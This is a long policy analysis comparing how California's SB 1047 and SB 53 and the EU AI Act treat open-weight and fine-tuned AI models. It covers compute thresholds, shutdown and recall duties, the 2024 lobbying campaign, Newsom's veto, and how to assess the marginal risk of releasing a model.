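Under the bill, a developer that did not qualify for the limited duty exemption could still train its model once it had put security measures and a safety protocol in place. It could then test the finished model and claim the exemption. The Chamber of Commerce was therefore wrong to claim that the bill prevented developers from training frontier models at all. It had argued that they had to establish that a model was safe before training it, but could not do so without training it. The committee nevertheless agreed that asking about a model's abilities before it existed was confusing, and removed the exemption.

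The bill would also not have regulated ordinary start-ups for fine-tuning someone else's model, despite fears that it would, though the reason differed between versions. Until June, it gave makers of derivatives almost no duties. Under the two June versions, it would have covered them only if they spent roughly $25 million or more on fine-tuning, at the prices of the time. After August, the $10 million minimum protected start-ups even if prices fell.

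The claim that developers had to guarantee safety was closer to the truth in February than in August. The February standard, reasonably excluding a possibility, was demanding, and developers had to certify the basis for their early determination under penalty of perjury. By August, the standard was reasonable care and the penalty of perjury was gone. The committee had added to the confusion by writing that the first developer was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model, although its own amendments required only reasonable assurance.

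Supporters oversimplified too. The committee wrote that the requirements affected only models costing over $100 million to train. This was true of the original models, but its own text had no dollar threshold for fine-tuning, so a company could have become a developer by spending about $30 million on it. *Guide to SB 1047* later said that the bill did not apply "at all" to people below the dollar thresholds. That was correct about their legal duties, apart from some whistleblower protections and the rules for operators of large computing clusters. But those people might still have lost access to new open models if the bill had led a large developer not to publish them.

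thezvi also wrote that nobody would have to "prove" anything. In a lawsuit, it would indeed have been up to the Attorney General to prove a violation. Outside court, developers of covered models still had to keep test records, pay for annual audits and have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines set out who counts as the provider of a modified model, whereas SB 1047 dealt with who had to take care that such a model did not cause a catastrophe. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modifier used more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

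A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model has duties only for the modification, so it adds information about its own changes and training data to the existing documentation. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties for its own version.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate it, the Commission uses the compute threshold for the model's tier instead. A modifier of a systemic-risk model then becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

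These substitutes are almost always stricter than the real threshold, because the original model usually took more compute than the minimum for its tier. A modifier therefore has a reason to find out how much compute the original model took, and a developer that keeps this figure secret can leave companies that build on its model subject to the stricter substitute. California's 5 June version avoided this problem by requiring the first developer to supply the necessary information.

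Below the one-third threshold, nobody counts as the provider of the modified version itself. The original provider remains responsible for the original model and, if that model poses systemic risk, must consider foreseeable modifications when assessing it. A company that builds the modified model into a product may have duties for the resulting AI system. The AI Act includes fines but no rules on compensation, so the one-third rule does not determine whom an injured person can sue.

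The EU threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model, while the final Californian one was fixed until the state changed it. If the original took 10^26 FLOP to train, the two are nearly the same, at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 3 × 10^25 in California. If it took 10^27 FLOP, a modifier has to use more than ten times as much compute to become a provider in the EU as it would have needed to become a developer in California. The proportional rule makes sense if the aim is to identify who did most of the work. The reason for a fixed threshold is that a company able to spend tens of millions of dollars on fine-tuning can afford to test the result, whatever the original model cost.

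### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $150 million and publishes the weights. The model exceeds both of SB 1047's thresholds for a covered model, and the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk. One company then fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP for $20 million. A second company fine-tunes the original model with 10^24 FLOP, which costs $400,000 at the first company's price per operation.

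The larger fine-tune uses 25 percent of the original compute and exceeds both parts of California's final test, so the company doing it would have become the developer of a new covered model. The EU threshold is a third of the original 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the same company does not become a provider. The smaller fine-tune falls below both thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold for the modifier in this example | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million | 10^24 FLOP, $400,000 |
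|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February to May 2024 | None | First developer responsible | First developer responsible |
| SB 1047, 5 June | More than 5 × 10^25 FLOP | First developer responsible | First developer responsible |
| SB 1047, 20 June | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Modifier responsible | First developer responsible |
| SB 1047, final | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | Modifier responsible | First developer responsible, despite the drafting error |
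| EU, original compute known | More than about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Modifier not a provider | Modifier not a provider |
| EU, original compute unknown | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Modifier a provider | Modifier not a provider |

The 5 June version would have left responsibility for the larger fine-tune with the first developer, because 5 × 10^25 is exactly 25 percent of the original compute and the rule required more than that to shift it. In the EU, the result depends on whether the company can find or estimate the original compute. If it can't, its fine-tuning compute is about 15 times the substitute threshold and it becomes a provider.

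Under the final Californian rule, the first developer would have kept some responsibility, even for the larger fine-tune. The developer's testing procedure would have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model capable of critical harm. If the developer had ignored an obvious danger of this kind, the Attorney General could have argued that both companies were at fault.

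For a violation that caused harm, the first developer faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of its computing cost, or $15 million, and up to $45 million for a repeat violation. The maximum for the company behind the larger fine-tune is less certain, because the bill based the penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model but did not specify whether a fine-tuned model's cost included the original training. For a first violation, the maximum was $2 million, or $17 million if the original training counted.

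The example's result under SB 1047 also depends on the price of computing. If the price halved, the larger fine-tune would cost exactly $10 million. The bill's threshold is more than $10 million, so the company would no longer be a developer. Its model would not be a derivative under the fine-tuning clause either, because the fine-tuning exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU result would stay the same, because the Commission's test does not include cost.

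## Shutting down or recalling a model whose weights are public

SB 1047 also required the developer of a covered model to be able to switch it off. A company can do this quickly on its own servers, but it cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. Opponents called the requirement a "kill switch". At least three times in 2024, California's legislators rewrote the definition that determined whether the requirement applied to downloaded copies. The EU's AI Act does not require a shutdown mechanism, but Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to recall a model.

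### Whose copies the developer had to stop

The California Legislature's February text defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation of a covered model, including all copies and derivative models", on every computer or storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented machines. A developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown before it started training the model, and had to keep that ability until it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability.

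The problem was the phrase "a person", which the bill defined as any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Read literally, the bill required the developer to be able to stop a copy on anyone's computer. On that reading, a developer that could not rule out hazards would have been unable to publish its weights at all. The bill gave shutdown duties to both developers and operators of large computing clusters, so "a person" may have been shorthand for whichever of them was carrying out the shutdown. But the bill also mentioned weights escaping "from the developer's custody", so its drafters did name the developer when they meant only the developer.

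Wiener promised to narrow the requirement in response to open-source developers' concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The 5 June version replaced "a person" with the original developer and cluster operators. It also excluded copies received under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. Standard open-source licences qualify, because anyone can accept one without asking. The California Chamber of Commerce still found the exclusion hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The exclusion might not have covered the largest companies' copies of Llama, because those companies need Meta's permission, whereas most people get the model under a standard licence.

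The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a shorter definition of a full shutdown, which the Assembly adopted on 20 June. The term now meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee wanted to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of into the model itself. It assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

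But only the part about derivatives mentioned control, so it was unclear whether downloaded copies were exempt. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, which suggested that it was exempt, but it also met the definition of a covered model because it had taken just as much computing power to train.

The legislators resolved this in August. The bill the California Legislature passed defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of "the training of a covered model", "a covered model controlled by a developer" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". A developer shutting down a model also had to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Calvin pointed out that the August amendments no longer named full shutdown or deletion of a model as court remedies, although a court could still have issued an injunction.

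### The kill-switch objection

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to the kill-switch requirement in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. Wiener had written that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm replied, correctly, that the bill set this limit for derivatives but not for covered models themselves. On 11 August, Wiener still maintained in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the bill clearly ended the duty once a developer had open-sourced a model. That was evidently the intention, but the bill did not make it explicit until the final amendments.

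Andreessen Horowitz's other arguments were weaker. It claimed that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer cannot know before training whether the law will cover its model. But developers plan and pay for computing in advance, so they would rarely spend $100 million on it unintentionally. The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. This would be a serious problem if developers had to build a remote off-switch into the files they distribute, but the bill did not require that. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, developers could decide for themselves how to perform a shutdown. A company can stop its own model by turning off the servers. An intruder could cause an outage this way, but any company that runs a large online service already faces this risk.

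The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI, made the more practical objection that the bill did not explain how a shutdown would work once other people had downloaded a model. Its statement, quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), mentioned a clause on benchmark performance that Wiener had dropped by June. The article appeared on 19 August, so the group was probably objecting to an older version of the bill.

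Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, claimed the shutdown provision would kill open-source AI. In *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), Brookings hesitated to call this a misrepresentation because the June wording was ambiguous. Brookings also wrote that earlier versions had unambiguously required developer control, which was not true of the February text.

Not every open-source organisation gave the shutdown duty the same importance. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a list of objections on 8 August, including the vagueness of "reasonable assurance" and the difficulty of vouching for derivatives, but did not mention the shutdown duty. The June amendment may have reassured them, or they may have had more pressing concerns.

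### Companies that build on someone else's model

The August amendment removed an impossible duty, but it did not help companies that relied on a model running on its developer's servers. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had argued in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that no entrepreneur would build a product around an AI system if its developer could "pull the plug at any time". Andreessen Horowitz also warned that start-ups could suddenly lose access if the Attorney General ordered a shutdown.

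Companies that use a model through an API face this risk even without a kill-switch law, because developers already withdraw old models for commercial reasons. A company with its own copy of the weights is safe from it, since the developer cannot shut down that copy. In its final form, the kill switch would have given cautious businesses another reason to choose open models, though Lofgren presented it as a threat to those models.

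Companies that fine-tuned a model on its developer's servers had more to lose from a full shutdown, which would have stopped their versions too because they were derivatives the developer controlled. The developer had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol and publish a redacted version, which would have given customers some idea of what to expect. But the bill did not entitle customers to notice, and the developer had to consider only disruption to critical infrastructure, not ordinary business losses.

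The bill also left unclear what counted as control. For example, a cloud company might sell access to an open model on its own servers, under a contract that lets the developer demand the model's removal. The bill did not specify whether that right was enough to give the developer control.

CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published an industry coalition's letter on 23 August that still objected to the kill switch and the rules for computing clusters. Under the final bill, a cluster operator had to be able to shut down a customer's computing resources if the customer used enough of them to train a covered model. This was the only shutdown duty that could have applied to a downloaded copy, because it fell on the company supplying the machines. It would rarely have mattered for published weights, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. The smallest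 cluster the bill covered could perform 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, and many users would not have needed one that large.

### When a published model proves dangerous

Developers could comply with the shutdown duty because it covered only copies they controlled, but this limit also meant that a shutdown would do little about a dangerous open model. If researchers discovered, three months after release, that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon, the developer could turn off its own servers, but everyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using the model. Someone planning an attack has good reason to use a private copy, which nobody monitors, so the shutdown would mostly affect ordinary customers.

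The shutdown duty might not have required the developer to close its download page, because a full shutdown meant stopping a model's operation, and a stored file is not operating. The bill's separate ban on making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have been more useful. A developer that kept offering the weights after learning of such a risk would probably have violated that ban. Removing the weights would have prevented new downloads from that page but would not have recalled existing copies.

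The developer's main chance to prevent misuse therefore comes before it publishes the weights. Brookings acknowledged that SB 1047 would make open release harder if a jury considered it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. The shutdown duty still had some value, but only if the developer found the danger during training or testing, while it held every copy and could shut them all down.

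### What the Commission could achieve under Article 93

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation has raised serious concerns. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make binding any commitments the provider offers. A provider that ignores a request can be fined.

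Article 93 gives the regulator more power to act on its own initiative than the final version of SB 1047 would have. Under the California bill, the developer would have written its own conditions for a shutdown, and the Attorney General would have had to go to court to force one. But the EU does not require a provider to prepare a shutdown mechanism in advance.

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, while recall means taking measures aimed at having a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider could comply with a recall by taking reasonable steps, even if some copies remained in use. A fine for failing to retrieve copies that other people had downloaded would be hard to defend in court.

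In the example of the biological weapon, a recall would have different effects depending on where the copies were:

- The provider could remove the weights from its own site and from its account on Hugging Face. This would stop casual users from finding them there, but the request concerns the EU market, so the provider might block downloads only in Europe.
- It could end access through its API and its own apps, which would work immediately for everyone using those services.
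- It could stop publishing updates, but this might do more harm than good. People who already had the model would keep the old version and miss any repairs. The Commission might do better to ask for a corrected version and a public warning.
- It could ask people to delete their copies, but often could not compel them. The Apache 2.0 licence, for instance, is irrevocable for users who follow its terms.

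National authorities would have to deal with companies that had built the model into products. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, which could end a hospital's or software company's use of the model in the EU. Neither they nor the Commission has a practical way to find every copy on private machines, especially those outside Europe.

### What hosts could do

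Article 93 applies to providers, not hosts, but the Commission could ask Hugging Face to cooperate voluntarily. The company could disable the original download page, attach a warning, or require people to request access. It could also automatically find and block identical copies that other users had uploaded, because identical files have the same digital fingerprint. Fine-tuning a model or converting it to another format changes the fingerprint, so Hugging Face would have to find modified versions through their descriptions, which uploaders can leave blank or falsify.

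The authorities might be able to compel some of this under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. National authorities can order a host to act against specific illegal content, and a host that knowingly stores such content can lose its liability protection if it does not remove the content promptly. It is unclear whether a recall request would make a model's weights illegal content, particularly if another user had uploaded them under a valid licence. The law also forbids authorities from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

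In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the internet forum 4chan, but people continued to share copies elsewhere.

The Commission would have much more influence if it acted before the weights were public. Offering a model through an API already counts as placing it on the EU market, so a staged release gives the Commission a chance to intervene. During Mistral's preview of Large 4, for example, the Commission could have asked the company to delay publishing the weights, and Mistral could have complied fully.

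## The campaign over SB 1047, the veto and SB 53

In August 2024, California's legislators limited SB 1047's shutdown requirement to copies of a model that the developer controlled. The change addressed one of the main complaints from open-source developers, but the bill's leading opponents stayed opposed. Few of them, if any, had asked for an exemption for open models. Some wanted amendments, some wanted the bill defeated, and others listed objections without saying which they wanted.

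### What each opponent wanted

The early opposition came mostly from trade associations. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that the bill impeded open source because it focused almost entirely on the developer's liability and ignored the other companies that adapt and use a model. The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to Fortune (2024). Meta, Hugging Face, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz were not among the registered opponents listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its hearing on 18 June.

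California's legislative committees record whether an organisation's position on a bill depends on amendments. The Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 outright. BSA, a software trade group, opposed it unless it was amended, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, would support it if it was amended. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill's special treatment of derivative models favoured the largest existing models and the companies building on them. Open-source advocates usually feared instead that the bill would hurt people who build on other companies' models.

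Y Combinator joined the campaign on 21 June with a letter signed by more than 140 start-up founders. About half of the companies Y Combinator supported worked on AI, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024). The founders objected to vague wording and to liability for misuse, and warned that the shutdown and testing duties could amount to a ban on open-source development. They also claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. This was wrong because a mistaken prediction is not perjury, which requires a deliberate lie.

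The founders called for a more "balanced approach" but did not draft one. Wiener (2024) complained on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that neither Y Combinator nor a16z had sent a detailed proposal. He had first asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023.

Meta sent Wiener a five-page letter in late June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the letter was the company's first public attack on state-level AI regulation. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required developers to meet standards that did not exist. In the published quotations, Sherman criticised the bill but did not propose an exemption. His complaint about missing standards would have applied equally to Meta's closed competitors.

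Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, sent seven objections on 2 August, including that the bill favoured closed models. Wiener had written that the bill protected open source; Ramaswamy replied that it contained no specific protections. An advisory committee on open-source AI could suggest tax credits, but the Legislature would have to pass them separately. Ramaswamy argued that the committee's guidelines could only add to open developers' duties, because courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable.

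Ramaswamy was right that the bill had no exemption for open models. The concern about guidelines was weaker, because the committee's evaluation guidelines were meant for open models that could not cause critical harm, and the developers of those models had little reason to fear a lawsuit under a bill about such harm.

The letter also misstated who the bill would cover. Ramaswamy wrote that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1, already exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Their total training compute did exceed that figure, but the clause applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model with that much compute. Wiener had pointed out in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so there was no covered model to fine-tune.

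An exemption could not have met several of the firm's objections. Ramaswamy argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states and that existing law already prohibited the harms it addressed, which are both reasons to have no such bill. But the firm did not demand the bill's withdrawal in the letter, and the only provision it specifically urged Wiener to reconsider was the requirement to certify risks under penalty of perjury.

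In the *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, organised by the free-market think tank R Street, the signatories asked legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. They conceded that it would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a gradual "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They also complained that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a competitor could train a similar model six months later for less than $100 million and escape the bill. If so, open models as capable as the best of 2024 would soon have been exempt too, which undercuts the coalition's prediction. The coalition had a better case that open models might fall behind future closed ones.

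### Hugging Face's position

Hugging Face made a formal submission jointly with Mozilla and EleutherAI. Their letter of 8 August went to Wiener, members of the Assembly and the governor's office. As published by Mozilla (2024), it asked for changes to the bill, and neither for an exemption nor for a veto. The signatories wanted:

- a fuller definition of "reasonable assurance"
- a second look at the duty to identify sufficient safety tests, especially for derivative models
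- clear rules for how the proposed Frontier Model Division would update the compute thresholds
- a broader definition of an open-source model.

The letter compared developers of open models to the maker of a word processor, who can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair for most misuse. But a word processor gives a kidnapper almost no help, while the bill concerned models that might make a catastrophe easier to cause.

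The June text of SB 1047 defined an open-source model as one that anyone may freely modify and redistribute. Mozilla and its co-signers wanted the definition to include models released with some legal or technical restrictions, and suggested that legislators consult the Open Source Initiative, which has long resisted such restrictions. In the European dispute over Llama, the pressure was for a narrower definition. The change to SB 1047 would have done little for developers because the bill gave open models no exemption. The definition mattered mainly for the advisory committee's work.

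After the Legislature passed the bill, Mozilla urged Newsom to consider the "serious harms" to open source but did not explicitly ask for a veto. The AI Alliance said a veto would allow a more balanced approach. Hugging Face is listed among the Alliance's founding members and collaborators, but this does not show that it wanted a veto, since Hugging Face's own letter offered to keep working on the bill.

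Individuals also lobbied Newsom. An *Open Letter* asked him to veto the bill, arguing mainly that it would "stifle open-source AI development". The letter listed 228 signatures, though at least four people appeared twice. Two Andreessen Horowitz partners and several Meta employees signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University.

### What the legislators changed

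| Request or complaint | Made by | Outcome by the end of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep start-ups that fine-tune models out of the bill | Andreessen Horowitz | June compute threshold and August cost minimum for derivative models |
| Limit the shutdown duty | CalChamber, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | June and August changes to the definition |
| Stop requiring assurances before training | CalChamber, R Street | Limited duty exemption removed in June, with basic duties for every covered model |
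| Drop the penalty of perjury | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz | Dropped in August |
| Clarify "reasonable assurance" | Mozilla and co-signers, Andreessen Horowitz | Replaced by "reasonable care" in August |
| Restrain the Frontier Model Division | Mozilla and co-signers, Andreessen Horowitz | Abolished in August, but another agency took over the compute thresholds |
| Recognise that testing standards do not exist | Meta | Developers to record specific tests before release instead of before training |
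| Broaden the definition of open source | Mozilla and co-signers | Not among the sponsors' list of August changes |
| Give open models specific protection | Andreessen Horowitz, as a complaint | A board seat, but no exemption |

The table does not show who caused each change. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, credited discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers. Closed developers also benefited from most of the changes. For example, legislators in August removed a rule requiring developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices, which both start-ups and larger companies had complained about.

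The board seat recognised the open-source community more clearly than any other concession. The committee's June amendments created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Frontier Model Division. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. Each house of the Legislature would choose one more. The Division would also have to take advice from the open-source community when it changed the compute thresholds.

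In August, legislators enlarged the board from five members to nine, adding experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, so the open-source member would have had one vote in nine. The advisory committee that Andreessen Horowitz distrusted apparently disappeared with the Division, since Calvin does not list it among the main responsibilities that legislators moved elsewhere. A board member could have argued for higher thresholds or guidance that suited open releases, but could not have excused an open developer from any duty in the bill.

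### Why the opposition held

Many opponents had objected from the start to more than the provisions that legislators changed. The Chamber of Commerce acknowledged in June that amendments had taken "important steps" for the open-source community, but it still objected that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signed by several trade groups, argued that the bill broke with California's tradition of "competition and openness". It added that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the EU's, which was true of the shutdown duty.

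In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the amendments but still found substantial problems with the bill. They argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the standards and tests needed to carry out the bill were underdeveloped. The bill's sponsors replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the federal standards agency had published detailed guidance in July and that the bill would not have required anyone to follow it. Both sides had a point, because developers had guidance on how to manage risks but no agreed test for whether a model was safe enough to publish.

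The amendments also kept the ban on publishing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the rule that mattered most to people who wanted unrestricted open release. A developer could still be sued over such a model. Understanding AI reported that critics feared this liability would discourage Meta from publishing weights. One signatory of the open letter complained that "reasonable care" was unclear. Another, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that developers would protect themselves by copying everyone else's precautions, which would discourage new approaches to safety.

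Critics of the campaign thought no amendment would have been enough. In reply to Meta, Wiener said some in the technology industry opposed all AI regulation, "no matter how limited or narrow". Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, accused Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of misleading people about the bill and described how disputed claims gained authority. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, cited the researcher Fei-Fei Li and several House members when she opposed the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi's and the House members' opposition in its own letter. A governor who counted these as separate judgements would have overestimated how many people had examined the bill independently.

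The critics' reading fits some opponents better than others. The AI Alliance wrote that the concerns it had raised in May "remain", without discussing any of the changes since. The National Venture Capital Association issued its *Request for Veto* (2024) on 12 September, well after the August amendments. But someone who believes developers should not be liable for released models could consistently oppose every version of the bill. Mozilla and its co-signers had offered specific changes, so it would be unfair to treat them as opponents of all regulation.

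The Legislature passed the bill despite the campaign. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate approved the amended text by 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Eight more senators voted against this milder version than against the stricter one in May. LAist reported that supporters included Elon Musk and former OpenAI employees. A poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, which was affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors, found that 77 percent of likely voters supported the legislation.

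### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

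The message does not mention open source, published weights, derivative models or the shutdown duty. Its emphasis on how people use AI is closer to the Chamber of Commerce's argument about high-risk applications, which concerned both open and closed models. Newsom's point about small models could count against open developers. Many downloadable models are small, including the public version of the protein-design model ESM3, and a law based on risk regardless of size might cover some that SB 1047 would not have.

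Newsom had, however, raised the open-source argument in public on 17 September, when he warned at a conference in San Francisco that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. Opponents had therefore persuaded him to take the argument seriously, or at least to repeat it. But he left it out of his veto message twelve days later, and there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

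thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe the official explanation. Newsom had first worried about the bill's effect on small developers and then complained that it did not cover small models. Lowering the threshold would have made a veto more likely, thezvi argued, and the real reason was probably concern for the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. The contradiction is a good reason to doubt the message, but it does not show which of these mattered. Even if lobbying was decisive, investors and trade groups had lobbied on many grounds besides open source.

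thezvi also warned opponents that they might come to regret Newsom's preference for regulating uses. Under such rules, companies that deploy AI could face long lists of things that their systems must or must not do. A developer of open weights could not control whether users followed them, and thezvi doubted that regulators would let open models ignore the rules for long.

### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop safeguards for AI. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

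SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzed the July version of the bill, explained that developers would have to describe whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, but that the state would not prescribe a standard. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time they released it. If they judged that the release would pose a catastrophic risk, they would have to explain why they were going ahead. SB 1047 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Replacing that ban with a disclosure requirement was a much larger concession to open developers than any of the 2024 amendments.

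The signed law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of training cost. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, up from the $100 million the committee proposed in July. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents.

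Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the July version of the bill, these incidents included theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or damage.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. When SB 1047 proposed similar protection, The Markup (2024) explained that existing California law mainly covered people who reported violations of the law, and a dangerous model might not violate any. The July text of SB 53 barred developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the bill's transparency rules to the authorities. This applies to open developers too, and it could be especially useful before a release, when a warning can still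 stop the company from publishing the weights.

SB 53 met milder opposition than SB 1047 had in 2024. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the July version, but the Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, offered to withdraw its opposition if legislators amended the bill. The Senate had already passed the bill 37–0. Legislators later dropped the committee's proposal for mandatory audits from 2030.

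### Publishing weights under SB 53

SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of deployment covers making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Someone who downloads weights can do all of these, so publishing them counts as deployment. The definition excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

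Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. Under SB 53, it must publish a safety framework, and it must publish a report on the model no later than the release. A closed developer has to publish the same framework and report. The framework must explain how the company protects "unreleased" weights from theft, so that requirement stops applying to this model's weights once they are published.

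After releasing an open model, the company must report incidents it discovers, even though it can't see who is using the model. The July version of the bill would have required a developer to describe its monitoring procedures only for models it controlled. The signed law requires a more general description of how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an open developer can rely on reports from users and researchers. The law does not require the company to be able to shut down any copy of the model, including its own. The committee's July proposal would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled.

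SB 53 also drops the institutions through which SB 1047 would have consulted the open-source community, including the Board of Frontier Models. The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer after hearing from that community and others. Under the signed law, the state's Department of Technology instead advises the Legislature on changes to the definition, starting by January 2027.

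California's compute threshold currently excludes some prominent open models that the EU regulates more strictly. Llama 3.1 and, very probably, Mistral Large 4 exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but fall well short of California's. The July version of SB 53 applied to all of a large developer's general-purpose models, so it could have required a report on a model of this size if its developer had trained a larger one. The signed law requires reports only on models that exceed the threshold, so a company can keep its largest model private and publish one below the threshold without reporting on it.

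## Evidence on the risks and benefits claimed for open models

Besides making legal arguments, the groups that lobbied for relief in Brussels and Sacramento claimed that publishing weights adds little risk, that developers cannot keep safeguards in place after release, that openness brings competition, scrutiny and better defences, and that regulation stops companies from publishing. Much of the evidence on these claims dates from 2025 and 2026, after the main lobbying over the AI Act and SB 1047 had ended.

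### How much risk a release adds

Someone planning an attack already has search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and older AI models. The marginal risk of a release is whatever it adds to these. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) breaks down into six steps:

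1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what the published weights add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, a model that writes convincing fraudulent emails might add little risk, because criminals could already write them and mail filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them.

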